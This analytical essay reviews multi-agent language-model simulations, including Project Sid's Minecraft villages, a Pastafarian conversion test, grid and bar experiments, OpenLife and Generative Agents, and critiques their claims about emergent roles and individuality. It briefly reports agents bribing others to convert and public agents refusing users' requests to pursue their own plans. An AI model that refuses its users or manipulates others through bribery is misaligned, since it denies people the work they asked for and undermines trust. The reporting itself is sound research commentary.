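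One run cannot establish that the towns developed local cultures. Each town had only about 33 initial residents with randomly generated personalities, and a couple of residents inclined to pranks could have set the topic in Clearwater. Woodhaven was in a forest, which may have encouraged its interest in ecology. Repeating the run would show whether Woodhaven takes up ecology every time, and giving the towns the same residents would show whether the differences came from the places or the people. Alisch and colleagues put Project Sid among the simulations that impose goals or roles on their agents, and argue that a single history cannot show whether a pattern is reproducible. In their own repeated world, 32 of 37 overall measures were stable from run to run, so a single run has some value, but the stable measures were broad ones, such as how readily a conversation became a lasting tie.

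The list of memes also includes "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which describes agents that relied too heavily on one resource. The summarising model searched for errors as well as ideas, so this malfunction appears in the same list as talent shows.

In a more controlled test, the experimenters started 20 agents in the town of Meadowbrook as priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion whose god is the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They gave each priest a description of itself as determined to spread its faith and unable to help inviting others. They counted any other agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a direct convert, and one that said only "pasta" or "spaghetti" as an indirect convert. Both groups grew throughout the run and were still growing after two hours. Priests and converts also spread these words to other towns.

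This measure shows that a phrase spread, but not that agents converted. An agent could count as a direct convert after asking what a Pastafarian was, or after declining to become one. The scoring rules let agents move from unconverted to indirect to direct convert but never back, so the total number of converts could not fall even if their enthusiasm did. The researchers do not report whether converts treated each other better than outsiders, gave up anything for the faith or disliked those who refused it, which are the signs that would distinguish loyalty from a topic of conversation.

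### Which groups the experimenters planted

The groups in these experiments had different origins, and none of them faced a rival that wanted the opposite.

| Group | Origin of its aim | Rival in the same run |
|---|---|---|
| Farmers, miners, guards and others | One village goal from the experimenters; the agents chose the jobs | None |
| Tax influencers | Written into their descriptions | None, because each run had only one camp |
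| Pastafarian priests | Written into their descriptions | No competing religion |
| Towns with favourite topics | Arose in the agents' goals and talk, from generated personalities | Other towns, with no reported hostility |

The paper reports no fighting between any of these groups. This is weak evidence of harmony, because the experiments gave the groups almost nothing to fight over and did not measure hostility. The experimenters gave the influencers and the priests their causes, while the groups that formed without a cause shared an aim or just a topic. Project Sid therefore shows that copies can adopt a planted cause and spread it, but not that they form opposing factions unprompted.

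Agents got in each other's way without being enemies. Altera's *What is Project Sid?*, a post that introduced the project, reports that groups advanced fastest through the game's technology when their members talked little and kept to their own goals, but agents biased too far in this direction failed at joint tasks. The post also describes a scenario in which a queen gave tasks to managers, who passed them to workers. If one agent failed to communicate, the mistake spread and the group moved further from what the queen had asked for.

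### How much of this emerged

The researchers set three conditions for genuine specialisation: agents should choose and change their own roles, develop those roles through interaction and experience without explicit direction, and act accordingly. The action logs give reasonable support for the claim that agents acted according to their roles, but the claim that there was no explicit direction is harder to accept.

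The experimenters told the agents to create an efficient village, marked the farmland, pasture, forest and mine on every agent's mental map, ruled out building, and told agents to stay with whatever they had started, but they never told any agent to farm. The resulting jobs closely match the places on the map. They also match the usual characters of a fantasy-game village, and Minecraft's own villages include farmers, fishermen and smiths. GPT-4o had learned these roles in training before it wrote the agents' goals, and the same model then sorted those goals into professions.

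The researchers acknowledge that their simulation cannot show institutions such as democracy, money or systems of communication arising from nothing, because the agents run on models trained on existing human knowledge. They add that the agents lack robust drives of their own, such as survival, curiosity and community.

Training can supply the list of jobs, but it does not explain the whole result. All 30 agents had the same training, and the ablated agents did not spread out across those jobs. Something in the run had to determine which agent took which job, and the ablation suggests it was the agents' knowledge of each other. The result is therefore a division of familiar roles. A stronger claim would need longer runs, no instruction to persist, and ideally some work for which human villages have no name. It would also help to apply the biologists' transfer test to a farmer whose memory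 has been cleared.

A later experiment suggests that newer models need much less scaffolding to divide up work. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) put four agents running Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon into a fresh world with the single objective of defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss, and left them to share out the work. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour in the chat, and within a minute another answered with a different plan, but they quickly settled on roles. One looked for food, one mined diamonds, one smelted iron and made tools, and one prepared a portal. The team killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

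These agents had no separate module for profiling each other and relied on the chat, their own memories and a shared memory. Their roles were also less fixed than the labels in the Sid villages. For example, the agent that had gathered food and supplies later destroyed six of the ten crystals that healed the dragon. The agents did not always take each other's word, even though they were copies of the same model. One agent burned to death and a second later reported that it was coming back with twelve blaze powder. Another pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

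This was a single run in which all four agents shared a goal, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that the model already knew a great deal about Minecraft. An early disagreement over plans ended within minutes, but there was only one dragon to kill, so no agent had anything to gain by holding out.

### The stories from the launch

Much of what people remember about Project Sid comes from its launch in September 2024 and does not appear among the paper's measurements. The most repeated story is that a priest was the simulation's most active trader because he was bribing the townsfolk to convert, as Slashdot's *1,000 Autonomous AI Agents Collaborating?* summarised the launch video. Retellings involved more agents. Tom's Guide's *A company gave 1,000 AI agents access to Minecraft* mentions "crooked priests", and BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village* describes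 a few agents that became corrupt and bribed their peers for influence.

The bribery may well have happened, but the paper measured words rather than trades, so it doesn't count the bribes, compare the priest with other traders or show whether the bribery happened in more than one run. If the priest did bribe people, his aim still came from his description and only the method would have been his own. That would be interesting, because an agent given a cause might then adopt tactics that no one had written for it.

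CryptoSlate's *Entirely AI populated civilization develops priest-led cults in Minecraft* reports two more stories. In one, a farmer called Olivia gave up her personal ambitions for the good of the village. In the other, the developers set up one world with a leader modelled on Donald Trump and another with a leader modelled on Kamala Harris, and let agents amend a shared constitution. Yang said that the Trump world passed laws for more police, while the Harris world pursued criminal justice reform and ended the death penalty. A model trained on American news would associate these policies with each name, and the developers chose the leaders. The tax experiment is stronger evidence because it tests the same idea under controlled conditions.

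One launch claim was that the agents collected about a third of all the items in Minecraft, which CryptoSlate took as a possible sign of the advantages of collaboration. In the paper, this figure combines what 49 agents found while exploring separately for four hours, under the same conditions as the isolated agents described earlier, so it does not measure collaboration. The description of a thousand agents left alone for days is also hard to reconcile with the published experiments, which lasted four hours at most.

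A Slashdot commenter objected that Minecraft has no mechanism for founding a religion and gives players no benefit for belonging to one. The objection applies to much of the social life in Project Sid. The agents gave up almost nothing by talking about faith or ecology, so their talk is a poor guide to what they would do if loyalty required a sacrifice.

### Loops and interventions

The developers have also described how much work it took to keep the societies going. Altera wrote that endless action loops, in which an agent repeats the same step, were a longstanding problem, and that giving agents a concise memory of ongoing events did much to reduce them. Yang told Mitchell that the software also made an agent bored if nothing interesting had happened to it for a while, which kept it active.

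Groups of agents also got stuck in loops. BBC Science Focus reports that some agents endlessly agreed with each other politely or chased goals they could not reach, and that the company, by then called Fundamental Research Labs, had to add mechanisms to break these cycles. Yang said the mechanisms were needed to make sure the society "wouldn't collapse". Copies of a model whose post-training made it obliging would be expected to agree politely, and a society of them may have no agent inclined to change the subject.

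The same company found its agents too independent when the public tried them. The agents sometimes refused users' requests and pursued their own plans instead. This is less at odds with the agreeable loops than it seems, because those arose when agents talked to each other at length. The villagers' shared description also said that they were independent and preferred to work alone, and the public agents may have had similar instructions. The company has since turned to office software, including an agent that works in spreadsheets, where customers want it to do as they ask.

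Yang does not say which simulations needed the added mechanisms, so some of the variety in the villages may have depended on developers intervening whenever the agents became too alike or too agreeable to get anything done.

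## Individuality among agents given no persona

Project Sid's identical villagers had a common goal and a map with several kinds of work, so they had reasons to take up different jobs. Some researchers test whether agents become different from one another without such reasons, giving every agent the same instructions, an empty memory, and no persona or task.

Spontaneous individuality means lasting differences among agents that started without personas. It is easy to confuse with random variation from sampling and with position effects, in which an agent's surroundings produce the difference. For example, an agent in a crowd will write more greetings than an agent in an empty corner, but if the experimenters swapped the two, the agent now in the crowd would probably write more. If the difference moved with the agent instead, the cause would be its memory, and the difference could reasonably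 be called the agent's own.

### Ten agents on an empty grid

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2024), in *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions in LLM-Based Communities*, placed ten agents at random on a 50 by 50 grid whose edges wrap around. All ten ran on Llama 2 7B, a small open model that Meta released in July 2023. Apart from a name and coordinates, every agent started with the same text. The simulation lasted 100 steps, and each step went as follows:

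1. Each agent writes a message, drawing on its memory and the messages it last received.
2. The harness delivers the message to every agent within five squares, diagonals included.
3. Each agent rewrites its memory as a summary of its situation, using the old memory and the new messages.
4. Each agent uses that memory to decide whether to move one square or stay where it is.

The memory is a single passage, so anything an agent leaves out of the new version disappears.

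The agents shared a strong bias toward moving right and up. They stayed put less than half as often as they made those moves, and they hardly ever moved left or down. They therefore drifted toward the same corner, and which agents met probably depended a good deal on where they had started.

The agents differed in how often they stayed in place. Agents 0, 1, 2 and 9 stayed often, while agents 3 and 7 did not. Agents 5 and 8 began to do so only after they had joined a group. Most of this variation seems to come from position, since an agent near others has a reason to stop and talk. However, agent 9 was near others only in the first step and still kept stopping for the rest of the run. This could reflect a lasting individual tendency, but one agent in one run is weak evidence, and it may have kept stopping because its memory repeated that it was standing still.

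The grid was empty, but the agents wrote about things on it. Words such as "cave" and "hill" spread through one group, and "treasure" and "trees" through another. Hashtags also spread within groups. Agent 0 wrote "#agent0", "#cooperation" and "#competition" in the first step, and its neighbour, agent 1, copied them. Agent 8 picked them up when it joined the group, and the group used them until step 34. This can happen without any difference in character, because one agent's message becomes part of another's context and the model reuses words it finds there.

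### What the personality test picked up

The most cited result is about personality. Takata and colleagues gave each agent the 93-question Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into 16 types on four either-or scales. Before the first step, nine agents tested as INFJ (introverted, intuitive, feeling, judging) and the tenth, agent 9, as INTJ (thinking instead of feeling). After 100 steps, there were five types: four ISTJ, three ENTJ, and one each of ESTJ, ESFJ and ISFJ.

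The type names make the change look more varied than it was. Counted scale by scale, the ten agents moved like this:

| Scale | Before step 1 | After step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted / introverted | 0 / 10 | 5 / 5 |
| Sensing / intuitive | 0 / 10 | 7 / 3 |
| Thinking / feeling | 1 / 9 | 8 / 2 |
| Judging / perceiving | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |

Only the first two scales separated the agents to any great extent. On the thinking scale, eight of the nine "feeling" agents switched in the same direction, so the run mostly moved them together. There was no change on the last scale.

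The test prompt probably explains the common shift. It was the prompt the agents used to choose moves, with a question in place of the instruction, so it included the agent's memory. That memory was empty at the start and held a passage about the agent's situation at the end. The test therefore compared Llama 2's answers with and without such a passage in the prompt. As with any questionnaire given to an agent with a memory, the answers may reflect the passage more than how the agent acts.

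The scores were also close to the dividing line. Takata and colleagues report that at the start the answers on the first three scales split roughly evenly, and they think that small differences in answers tipped agent 9 into another type. With about 23 questions to a scale, one changed answer can turn a 12–11 split into an 11–12 split and change a letter. Suppose the three scales were still that close at step 100, and each fell either way by chance. Eight types would then be equally likely, and the expected number of different types among ten agents would be

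8 × (1 − (7/8)¹⁰) ≈ 5.9

The experiment found five types among ten agents, no more than coin-flipping on three scales would produce. This calculation doesn't show that the types were random, because the final scores may have been further from the middle of the scales.

The later differences probably came from the agents' memories and not just from sampling noise. Agents 0 to 7 gave identical answers to all 93 questions at the start, so repeated sampling changed very little when their contexts were nearly the same. Nobody checked this at step 100, though copying an agent's state and giving the test twice would have been enough.

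Takata and colleagues also reran the experiment, varying the distance that messages could travel from 0 to 25 squares and running each setting ten times. At distance 0 the agents never heard one another, so those runs serve as a control for social contact. More personality types appeared when messages could travel, which is the best evidence in the paper that contact mattered. But ENTJ was the most common type in every setting, including distance 0, and agents 3 and 7, which rarely stopped, also ended the main run as ENTJ. ENTJ may simply be what this model tends to answer after 100 steps of writing summaries. The paper compares the settings using pie charts without a statistical test, and the runs do not show whether an agent that restarts on the same square ends with the same type.

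The authors interpret the ISTJ and ENTJ results as a split between followers and leaders, based on the standard descriptions of the types. They report no case of an ENTJ agent leading the others.

The journal version, *Spontaneous Emergence of Agent Individuality Through Social Interactions* (2024), keeps the main results and reports that GPT-4 also showed the movement bias, so a quirk of Llama 2 can't be the whole explanation. It also argues that the agents diverged because of their interaction, not because of sensitivity to initial conditions. The silent control gives that some support, but the experiment never held the starting positions fixed while changing who talked to whom. The new version also doesn't repeat the personality test on a stronger model. Llama 2 7B is now very old, and a small model is probably easier to sway with a paragraph of text.

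### A bar that fills up

The same group's next study, *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), used a better model and had the agents compete for space in a bar. It adapted a puzzle that the economist Brian Arthur posed in 1994, in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar that is pleasant only while it is less than about 60% full. If everyone reasons alike, they all go or all stay at home.

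Twenty GPT-4o agents spent 1,000 steps on a grid with a bar in the middle, which became uncomfortable once 12 of them were inside. Agents inside learned whether the bar was comfortable, but no agent knew the headcount. The prompt did not tell agents to go in, but most did. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above the limit, so the agents shared the space only tolerably.

Some agents stayed outside the bar until the end of the run. In one run, agent 18 repeatedly left the bar when it was crowded and explained that it was making room for others. Takata and colleagues call this an altruistic role that nobody had programmed, but they do not report how often such an agent appeared in the other runs, or whether agent 18 would have behaved the same way in a different spot. Leaving was common. Agents inside chose to stay on 76.5% of their moves when the bar was comfortable and 42.4% when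 it was crowded, so agent 18 stood out partly for the reason it gave.

The messages suggest that what an agent wrote depended on its location, not on a fixed role. Agents heading for the bar alone invited others, agents in groups outside wrote about waiting, and agents inside wrote about the good atmosphere. The same agent wrote all three kinds of message at different times.

The agents' locations may also explain an apparent effect of their individual histories. When the bar first became crowded, the agents that stayed for the next 50 steps had already been inside significantly longer than those that left, which Takata and colleagues call behavioural inertia. The study's movement data show that agents in an uncrowded bar drift toward its centre, so newcomers would be nearer the edge, where a step or two takes them outside.

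Agents outside the bar stayed put on 81.2% of moves when it was crowded and 39.0% when it was not. The paper interprets this as a waiting strategy. But agents outside could not hear those inside, so they could know about the crowd only from their own memory or from someone who had left. The bar also became crowded late, after the groups outside had had time to settle.

Some of the sociability came from the word "bar". When Takata and colleagues replaced it with "library" and changed nothing else, agents went in one by one instead of gathering first. All the copies had learned the same ideas about bars and libraries in training, and these ideas were enough to make the whole group coordinate without being told to.

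In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied the same puzzle and found more sharply divided agents, which they sorted into aggressive, conservative and opportunistic types. But the 154 agents did not start out alike, because they had each received one of six descriptions, five of which set a temperament such as risk-averse or contrarian. The agents also could not communicate.

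### Six agents on the open internet

Masumori and colleagues ran the OpenLife agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, longer than the grid experiments lasted. The agents kept websites, wrote posts, and had to manage a budget. They also took up projects that no one had assigned. One agent, sami, wrote essays and sold a small book of them for $5. Another, uro, composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and a third, liv, made animations out of text characters.

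As the section on measurement described, the agents' unprompted writing grew easier to tell apart over the spring, while their shared chat did not. A plausible reason is that each agent has two text files, SOUL and IDENTITY, that describe who it takes itself to be. The harness feeds them to the model every time the agent wakes, and the agent can rewrite them. Early in the run, sami was waking every five minutes, which used most of its budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it chose its name and rewrote its SOUL file around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up". That greeting was part of every context from then on. A small difference in such a file can therefore last for weeks, and the agent can build on it.

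The agents also took up different social positions. Others addressed sami most often, liv addressed others most often, and nyx stayed on the edge of the group. Seniority and model choice could account for much of this pattern, since sami was the first agent in the deployment and nyx ran on Gemma, a smaller model on the researchers' own hardware.

OpenLife does not clearly show individuality arising spontaneously. The agents ran on four different model families, and the paper does not reproduce the first versions of the identity files, so it is unclear whether the agents began with the same profile. The platform's default instructions called the agent a personal assistant and told it not to pursue goals of its own. In late April, while the agents were running, Masumori and colleagues removed these instructions and described the agents as artificial life. Unprompted activity then climbed steeply,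 and separability peaked a few weeks later. They acknowledge that they cannot separate emergence from the effect of the new description. They add that the agents could find out about the project online and sometimes discussed it, that humans repaired faults and set up accounts, and that from 9 May each agent received $15 a day because none could support itself.

The published score pools all six agents, but two pairs shared a model. Sami and uro both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and liv and ne both ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each pair's score, calculated separately, had risen over the twelve weeks, it would show that copies of one model grew apart.

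### Private memory and public talk

All three studies found agents whose public messages were alike but whose private material varied. On the empty grid, messages fell into a few clusters of similar content, while memories were scattered. In the bar study, messages formed three clusters that matched the three situations, while memories differed from agent to agent. In OpenLife, the agents' unprompted writing varied.

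Most of this individuality comes from the agent loop. Every agent that hears a message gets it in its context, so agents in a conversation write from partly identical text, but each agent's memory enters only its own context. Two agents that have heard the same ten messages will still hold different summaries of them. Because each new version of a memory builds on the last, a detail that only one agent recorded can survive for many steps.

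On the empty grid, the population covered more topics as the message range increased, but agents wrote about each topic in more similar ways. When every message reached every agent, hardly any new hashtags appeared.

The contrast between varied memories and uniform chat is weaker evidence of individuality than it seems, because these measures compare content. A summary of an agent's situation is likely to mention its position and neighbours, which differ for every agent. Replies to the same message are likely to share a subject. The same contrast could therefore appear even if all the agents had the same outlook.

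Private differences can still affect behaviour. On the empty grid, the harness had each agent choose its moves based on its memory, so two agents that sounded the same in conversation could walk in different directions. Judging the copies by their public channel alone would therefore overestimate how alike they were.

### Close pairs and loose pairs

Public talk does not always converge across a whole population. In *Evolving AI Collectives Enhance Human Diversity and Enable Self-Regulation*, Lai, Potter and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated cocktail party for ten Claude 2.1 agents with no assigned roles, relationships or goals. In each of 30 rounds, agents sent invitations, accepted or declined them, and talked in pairs until one partner left.

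As the party went on, the agents increasingly invited partners they already knew. Lai and colleagues compared the conversations of "tight" pairs, which talked more than five times, with those of looser pairs. They measured how far each conversation's embedding lay from the average of all conversations. Tight pairs' conversations moved away from the average over time (p = .017), while loose pairs' conversations moved toward it (p = .004). A repeat with Claude 3 Opus gave consistent results.

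This fits the grid experiment, where one group talked about caves and another about treasure. If agents in the same conversation come to sound alike while separate conversations drift apart, character may belong to the group or pair, and each agent may show the character of whichever group or partner it is currently with. But the embeddings again measure subject matter, and two partners who have talked six times have probably moved on from introductions to a specific topic, so the differences may reflect topic rather than character.

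Lai and colleagues also asked agents to build a sentence from seven unrelated words and measured how varied the sentences were. One agent asked repeatedly scored 0.078. Agents working in the pairs they had chosen at the party scored 0.091, which was not significantly higher (p = .254). Thirty rounds of socialising had therefore made these pairs' sentences little more varied than repeated samples from one agent. Pairs of agents that had been far apart in the network scored 0.110, significantly more than the single agent (p = .001). This suggests that distant agents had different material to combine, although the increase could also come partly from having two contributors instead of one.

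The narrowing of agents' social circles is the better-supported finding. Alisch and colleagues saw it in all ten runs of their simulation, where 50 agents on another model contacted many others at first and ended with a few lasting pairs. Lai and colleagues suggested that their agents might be copying the human preference for similar people, but in Alisch and colleagues' later study, similarity of personality hardly predicted which pairs lasted. Pairs whose emotional tone matched and was unusually strong in their first two hours of contact became lasting partners at 1.24 times the usual rate. These agents had written personas, so the results cannot show where differences between agents without personas come from. But they make it plausible that if two copies happen to start well, this can determine whom each talks to for days.

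### Newer attempts

Two studies from 2026 return to agents without personas, though neither repeats the original experiment exactly. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture*, Liu (2026) started five identical agents, which settled into distinct personalities in each of 30 runs. These personalities came from a numerical model with no language model in it. Each agent had a randomly wandering "life path", and a feedback rule strengthened whichever mood suited that path. The agents did not influence each other in this part of the work. Liu then gave a language model each agent's numerical profile and asked it to speak in character. The resulting self-descriptions differed from one another more than those of a control group did, which shows that a language model can express differences it is given.

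In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) had groups of agents discuss a project, such as a budget for a food delivery app, knowing only their own nickname and the others' nicknames. Two language models labelled each message for behaviours such as leading, agreeing and making small talk, and El Kandoussi compared how often each agent showed each behaviour. On a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each behaviour, the average similarity between agents was 0.56 in groups of different models and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Llama 3.3 70B.

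The copies were not identical, but the 0.85 figure does not establish that they had developed individual styles. An agent contributed only about 11 messages to a typical conversation, so few that chance alone would make two identical agents' profiles differ. Agents working alone showed almost none of the labelled behaviours, which El Kandoussi takes as proof that the profiles emerge from interaction. Some of this absence is inevitable, since behaviours such as agreement require another agent.

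The gap between 0.56 and 0.85 is relevant to OpenLife, where most agents differed in model as well as history. Model differences alone cannot explain the rise in separability, because the score began near zero and the models did not change. But they may well explain part of how far apart the agents ended up once the instructions to behave as assistants were gone.

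## Written persona versus accumulated memory

The ten agents on the empty grid had no personas, so only their positions, their experiences and chance could set them apart. Most long simulations also start each agent with a written persona. If a farmer agent is stubborn after a week, the stubbornness may come from its persona or from its memories of a series of bad bargains.

Whether differences come from personas or memory affects how far copies of one model would diverge in use. A company can easily give a million copies the same written persona, and if differences come mainly from personas, those copies should stay alike. But if memory can also produce differences, copies that keep memories will tend to grow apart, because each deals with different people and problems and the company cannot easily give them all the same experiences.

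### Swapping one and keeping the other

In an ordinary run, persona and memory vary together because each agent has both its own persona and its own past. A researcher can separate their effects by giving agent A the memory of agent B while A keeps its persona. If A still acts as it did before, the difference between the two agents came from their personas. If it acts like B, the difference came from their memories. Removing memory altogether would show whether agents need it, but not whether it makes them differ from each other.

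Most results will fall somewhere in between, and a simple index gives the position:

donor-likeness = (swapped agent − unchanged agent) / (donor − unchanged agent)

Suppose A sends 10 messages a day and B sends 50, and A sends 34 once it has B's memory. The index is (34 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 0.6, so B's memory has moved A's message rate 60% of the way to B's.

Such a swap also carries over some of B's persona, because B wrote its memory while it had that persona. Alisch and colleagues point out that an agent with an anxious persona is more likely to record that others ignored it than an agent absorbed in a task.

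### Twenty-five residents and their seed paragraphs

The best-known early simulation did not separate written persona from accumulated memory. *Generative Agents* ran 25 agents on gpt-3.5-turbo for two simulated days in a virtual town called Smallville. The researchers wrote a one-paragraph description of each agent. They described John Lin, for example, as a pharmacy shopkeeper who loves to help people, lives with his wife Mei and their son Eddy, and thinks his neighbour Sam Moore is kind. The harness split each description at its semicolons and stored every phrase as one of the agent's first memories, in the same database as its later experiences. The researchers called this database the memory stream.

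Many prompts also contained a short summary of the agent. The agent's name, age and a few innate traits, such as "friendly, outgoing, hospitable", were fixed. The model wrote the rest from memories that the harness retrieved about the agent's character, occupation and recent progress. It rewrote this part at intervals, so the description could change with the agent's experiences.

To choose which memories to retrieve, the harness scored every one and used those with the highest scores:

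score = recency + importance + relevance

The harness multiplies recency by 0.995 for every simulated hour since it last retrieved the memory. The model rates importance once, when the memory is new, as a whole number from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking out a crush. Relevance is the similarity between the embeddings of the memory and the current situation. The harness rescales each quantity so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weights.

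Suppose a made-up baker has three memories when a stranger asks for flour on credit:

| Memory | Hours since last retrieval | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled values | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baker loves to help customers (seed) | 48 | 6 | 0.60 | 0 + 0.57 + 0.75 | 1.32 |
| A customer stole from the till | 24 | 9 | 0.70 | 0.48 + 1 + 1 | 2.48 |
| The baker swept the floor | 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

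The theft ranks first, so the reply will probably be wary. But if the harness had retrieved the seed phrase an hour ago for another customer, the phrase's recency score would rise to 1 and the theft's would fall to 0, giving totals of 2.32 for the phrase and 2.00 for the theft. A real prompt has room for many memories, so the model would usually receive both. Still, a written trait can keep its influence because the harness keeps retrieving it, while an upsetting event can drop out of the prompt even though it is still in the database.

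The harness triggered the reflections described earlier when the importance scores of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. The model received the latest 100 memories and proposed three questions that those memories could answer. The harness retrieved memories for each question, and the model wrote insights and cited the memories that supported them. The harness then stored these reflections in the memory stream. In one test, the researchers asked Klaus Mueller, a sociology student, whom he would choose to spend an hour with. He picked Wolfgang, a dormitory neighbour he met often but only in passing, when he had only raw observations, but chose Maria, who shared his enthusiasm for research, when he also had reflections.

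Plans also went into the memory stream. The model sketched each day in five to eight parts, then divided those into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, Klaus would eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1 p.m., because lunch is plausible at each of those times.

To measure what each component contributed, the researchers interviewed agents at the end of the two days, with all of their memory and with parts of it switched off. Crowdworkers also watched a replay of an agent's life and answered in its voice. A hundred people ranked the answers by believability, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system for ranking video game players. Agents with full memory rated 29.89, those without reflections 26.88, and those without reflections or plans 25.64. The crowdworkers rated 22.95, and agents with no access to the memory stream rated 21.21. If the researchers used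 TrueSkill's standard settings, agents with full memory would beat those without reflections in about 69% of comparisons and those without any memory in about 93%.

These rankings do not separate the effect of persona from that of experience. The seed phrases were in the same memory stream as later events, so blocking an agent's access to the stream presumably removed its description along with its record of events. The evaluators also judged whether an answer was believable for one agent, and an agent can be believable even if it is much like the others.

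Over the two days, the share of pairs of town residents who knew of each other rose from 16.7% (about 50 of 300 possible pairs) to 74% (222 pairs). The researchers had also planted two pieces of news with one agent each. By the end, eight agents knew that Sam Moore was running for mayor, and 13 knew that Isabella Rodriguez was planning a Valentine's Day party at the café. Isabella gathered materials and decorated with the help of her friend Maria. Of the twelve agents who had heard about the party, five came, three said they had something else to do, and four said they were interested but had made no plan to go.

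Much of this was already in the agents' seed descriptions, which specified their occupations, families and first friendships, as well as Sam's candidacy, Isabella's plan for the party and the crush that led Maria to invite Klaus. Experience mainly added acquaintances, knowledge and appointments, so the agents came to differ in memories and relationships. There is less evidence that it changed their personalities, and the changes the researchers noticed made agents more alike. Isabella rarely refused her neighbours' suggestions for the party, even unsuitable ones, and later said she was very interested in English literature. The researchers suspected that post-training had made the agents too cooperative. Klaus, whose research was on gentrification, said in his interview that he was inspired by medication development and mathematical patterns in nature.

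Running the town cost thousands of dollars and took several days, and the researchers reported a single run. Nobody knows whether Maria would have invited Klaus in a second run, or which of the same relationships would have formed.

### The same world ten times

Alisch and colleagues could address that kind of question because they repeated their simulation ten times, for about 700 hours in total. The 50 agents ran on Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model. Each had a fixed persona from a published collection and started with an empty memory, choosing what to record in it. The agents had no task. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and they woke when a notification arrived or after 30 minutes without activity. The runs differed only because of random sampling and its effects on timing.

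In every run, the agents' contacts narrowed to a few lasting pairs. Alisch and colleagues counted two agents as in contact during an hour if one had messaged, mentioned or read the other, and counted a pair as lasting after seven such hours in a row. Of the pairs that were in contact but not yet lasting, 56.5% fell silent in the next hour and 4.2% became lasting. Only 1.4% of silent pairs resumed contact each hour, while 81.4% of lasting pairs stayed in contact from one hour to the next. About 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs were lasting in each world. Because reading counts as contact, some of these pairs may be closer to one agent regularly reading another than to a friendship.

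Twenty-three pairs lasted in at least four of the ten worlds, compared with an average of 12.2 in reshuffled networks that kept each agent's number of partners. Six lasted in at least five worlds, compared with 2.2. There was no excess below four worlds. When the threshold was three worlds, 56 pairs lasted, compared with 53.3 after reshuffling. Particular agents do seem to suit each other, but this accounts for roughly a dozen of the 544 pairs that lasted in at least one world. Every run began with the same personas and empty memories, so the excess must come from what the agents started with, and most of the other pairings from what happened in each run.

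Similarity of personality hardly predicted which pairs lasted. The emotions and traits that agents expressed at first contact predicted it better. Alisch and colleagues scored 11 emotions and 241 traits by passing each message through a separate language model and using activation probes, which measure the strength of a concept such as "loving" in the model's internal state. Pairs whose expression was similar and unusually strong became lasting at a rate of 5.2% to 5.4% an hour, compared with 2.5% to 3.7% for mismatched pairs.

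First-contact expression adds almost nothing to the prediction once the amount of talking is included. Alisch and colleagues trained statistical models on nine worlds and predicted lasting pairs in the tenth. They scored each model by how often it ranked a pair that lasted above one that did not, so chance would score 0.50. Similarity of persona scored 0.55 and first-contact expression scored 0.65. A model using how much the pair talked and replied in those first hours, together with how active the two had been before, scored 0.75, and adding expression raised that by only 0.001. Matching in tone may lead agents to talk more, or it may just accompany a lively exchange.

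Personas had a clearer effect on each agent's usual manner. Alisch and colleagues tested the agents' personalities at the first checkpoint, when their memories were still empty, and compared the results with what the agents expressed during the runs. The first test predicted an agent's average level on 199 of the 241 traits but on only two of the 11 emotions. On average, it explained 58% of the differences between agents, compared with 10% when the researchers shuffled the agents' labels. However, the researchers averaged each agent's expression over all ten runs, which favours persona because it removes most of the effect of any one run's history.

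Of the world's 37 measures, 32 counted as stable under a lenient criterion, which required a standard deviation across the ten runs of less than 0.71 times the mean. The median ratio was much lower, at 0.17. The five measures that failed tracked whether similar agents paired with each other. Their averages were close to zero, so even small variations between runs would be large in comparison.

### Exchanging memories between agents

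To compare the effects of persona and memory, Alisch and colleagues added a 51st agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to a separate world. They tested saved copies of the agents on 40 tasks that give 105 measures of personality and behaviour. The authoritarian agent averaged about 14 standard deviations outside the group of ordinary agents on these measures.

They then paired the authoritarian agent with 20 ordinary ones and made two exchanges with each. In one, the ordinary agent kept its persona and received the authoritarian agent's memory. In the other, the authoritarian persona received an ordinary agent's memory, which amounts to giving the ordinary agent a new persona. The results are distances from the centre of the ordinary group, on a scale where 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached:

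| Persona | Memory | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Alisch and colleagues summarise each exchange as moving the recipient about 60% of the way to its donor. Measured from the ordinary agents' value of 0.187, the new memory covers 59% of the gap and the new persona 53%. Memory moved the recipient farther in 15 of the 20 pairs. The average difference was significant (p = .022) but only about a tenth of the distance either exchange produced. If persona and memory were independent and their effects added up, the two shares would total 100%. They total about 112%, which would fit a memory that already contains some of its author's persona, although distances of this kind do not have to add up exactly.

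The spread of the results also suggests that memory matters at least as much as persona. The 20 agents' distances had a standard deviation of 0.043 when they had different personas and the same authoritarian memory, and 0.075 when they had the same authoritarian persona and different memories.

An agent's distance from the centre shows that it has become unusual, but not that it has become more like the donor. The plot of the two main directions of variation suggests that the altered agents did move towards the donor, since they lie between the ordinary group and the authoritarian agent.

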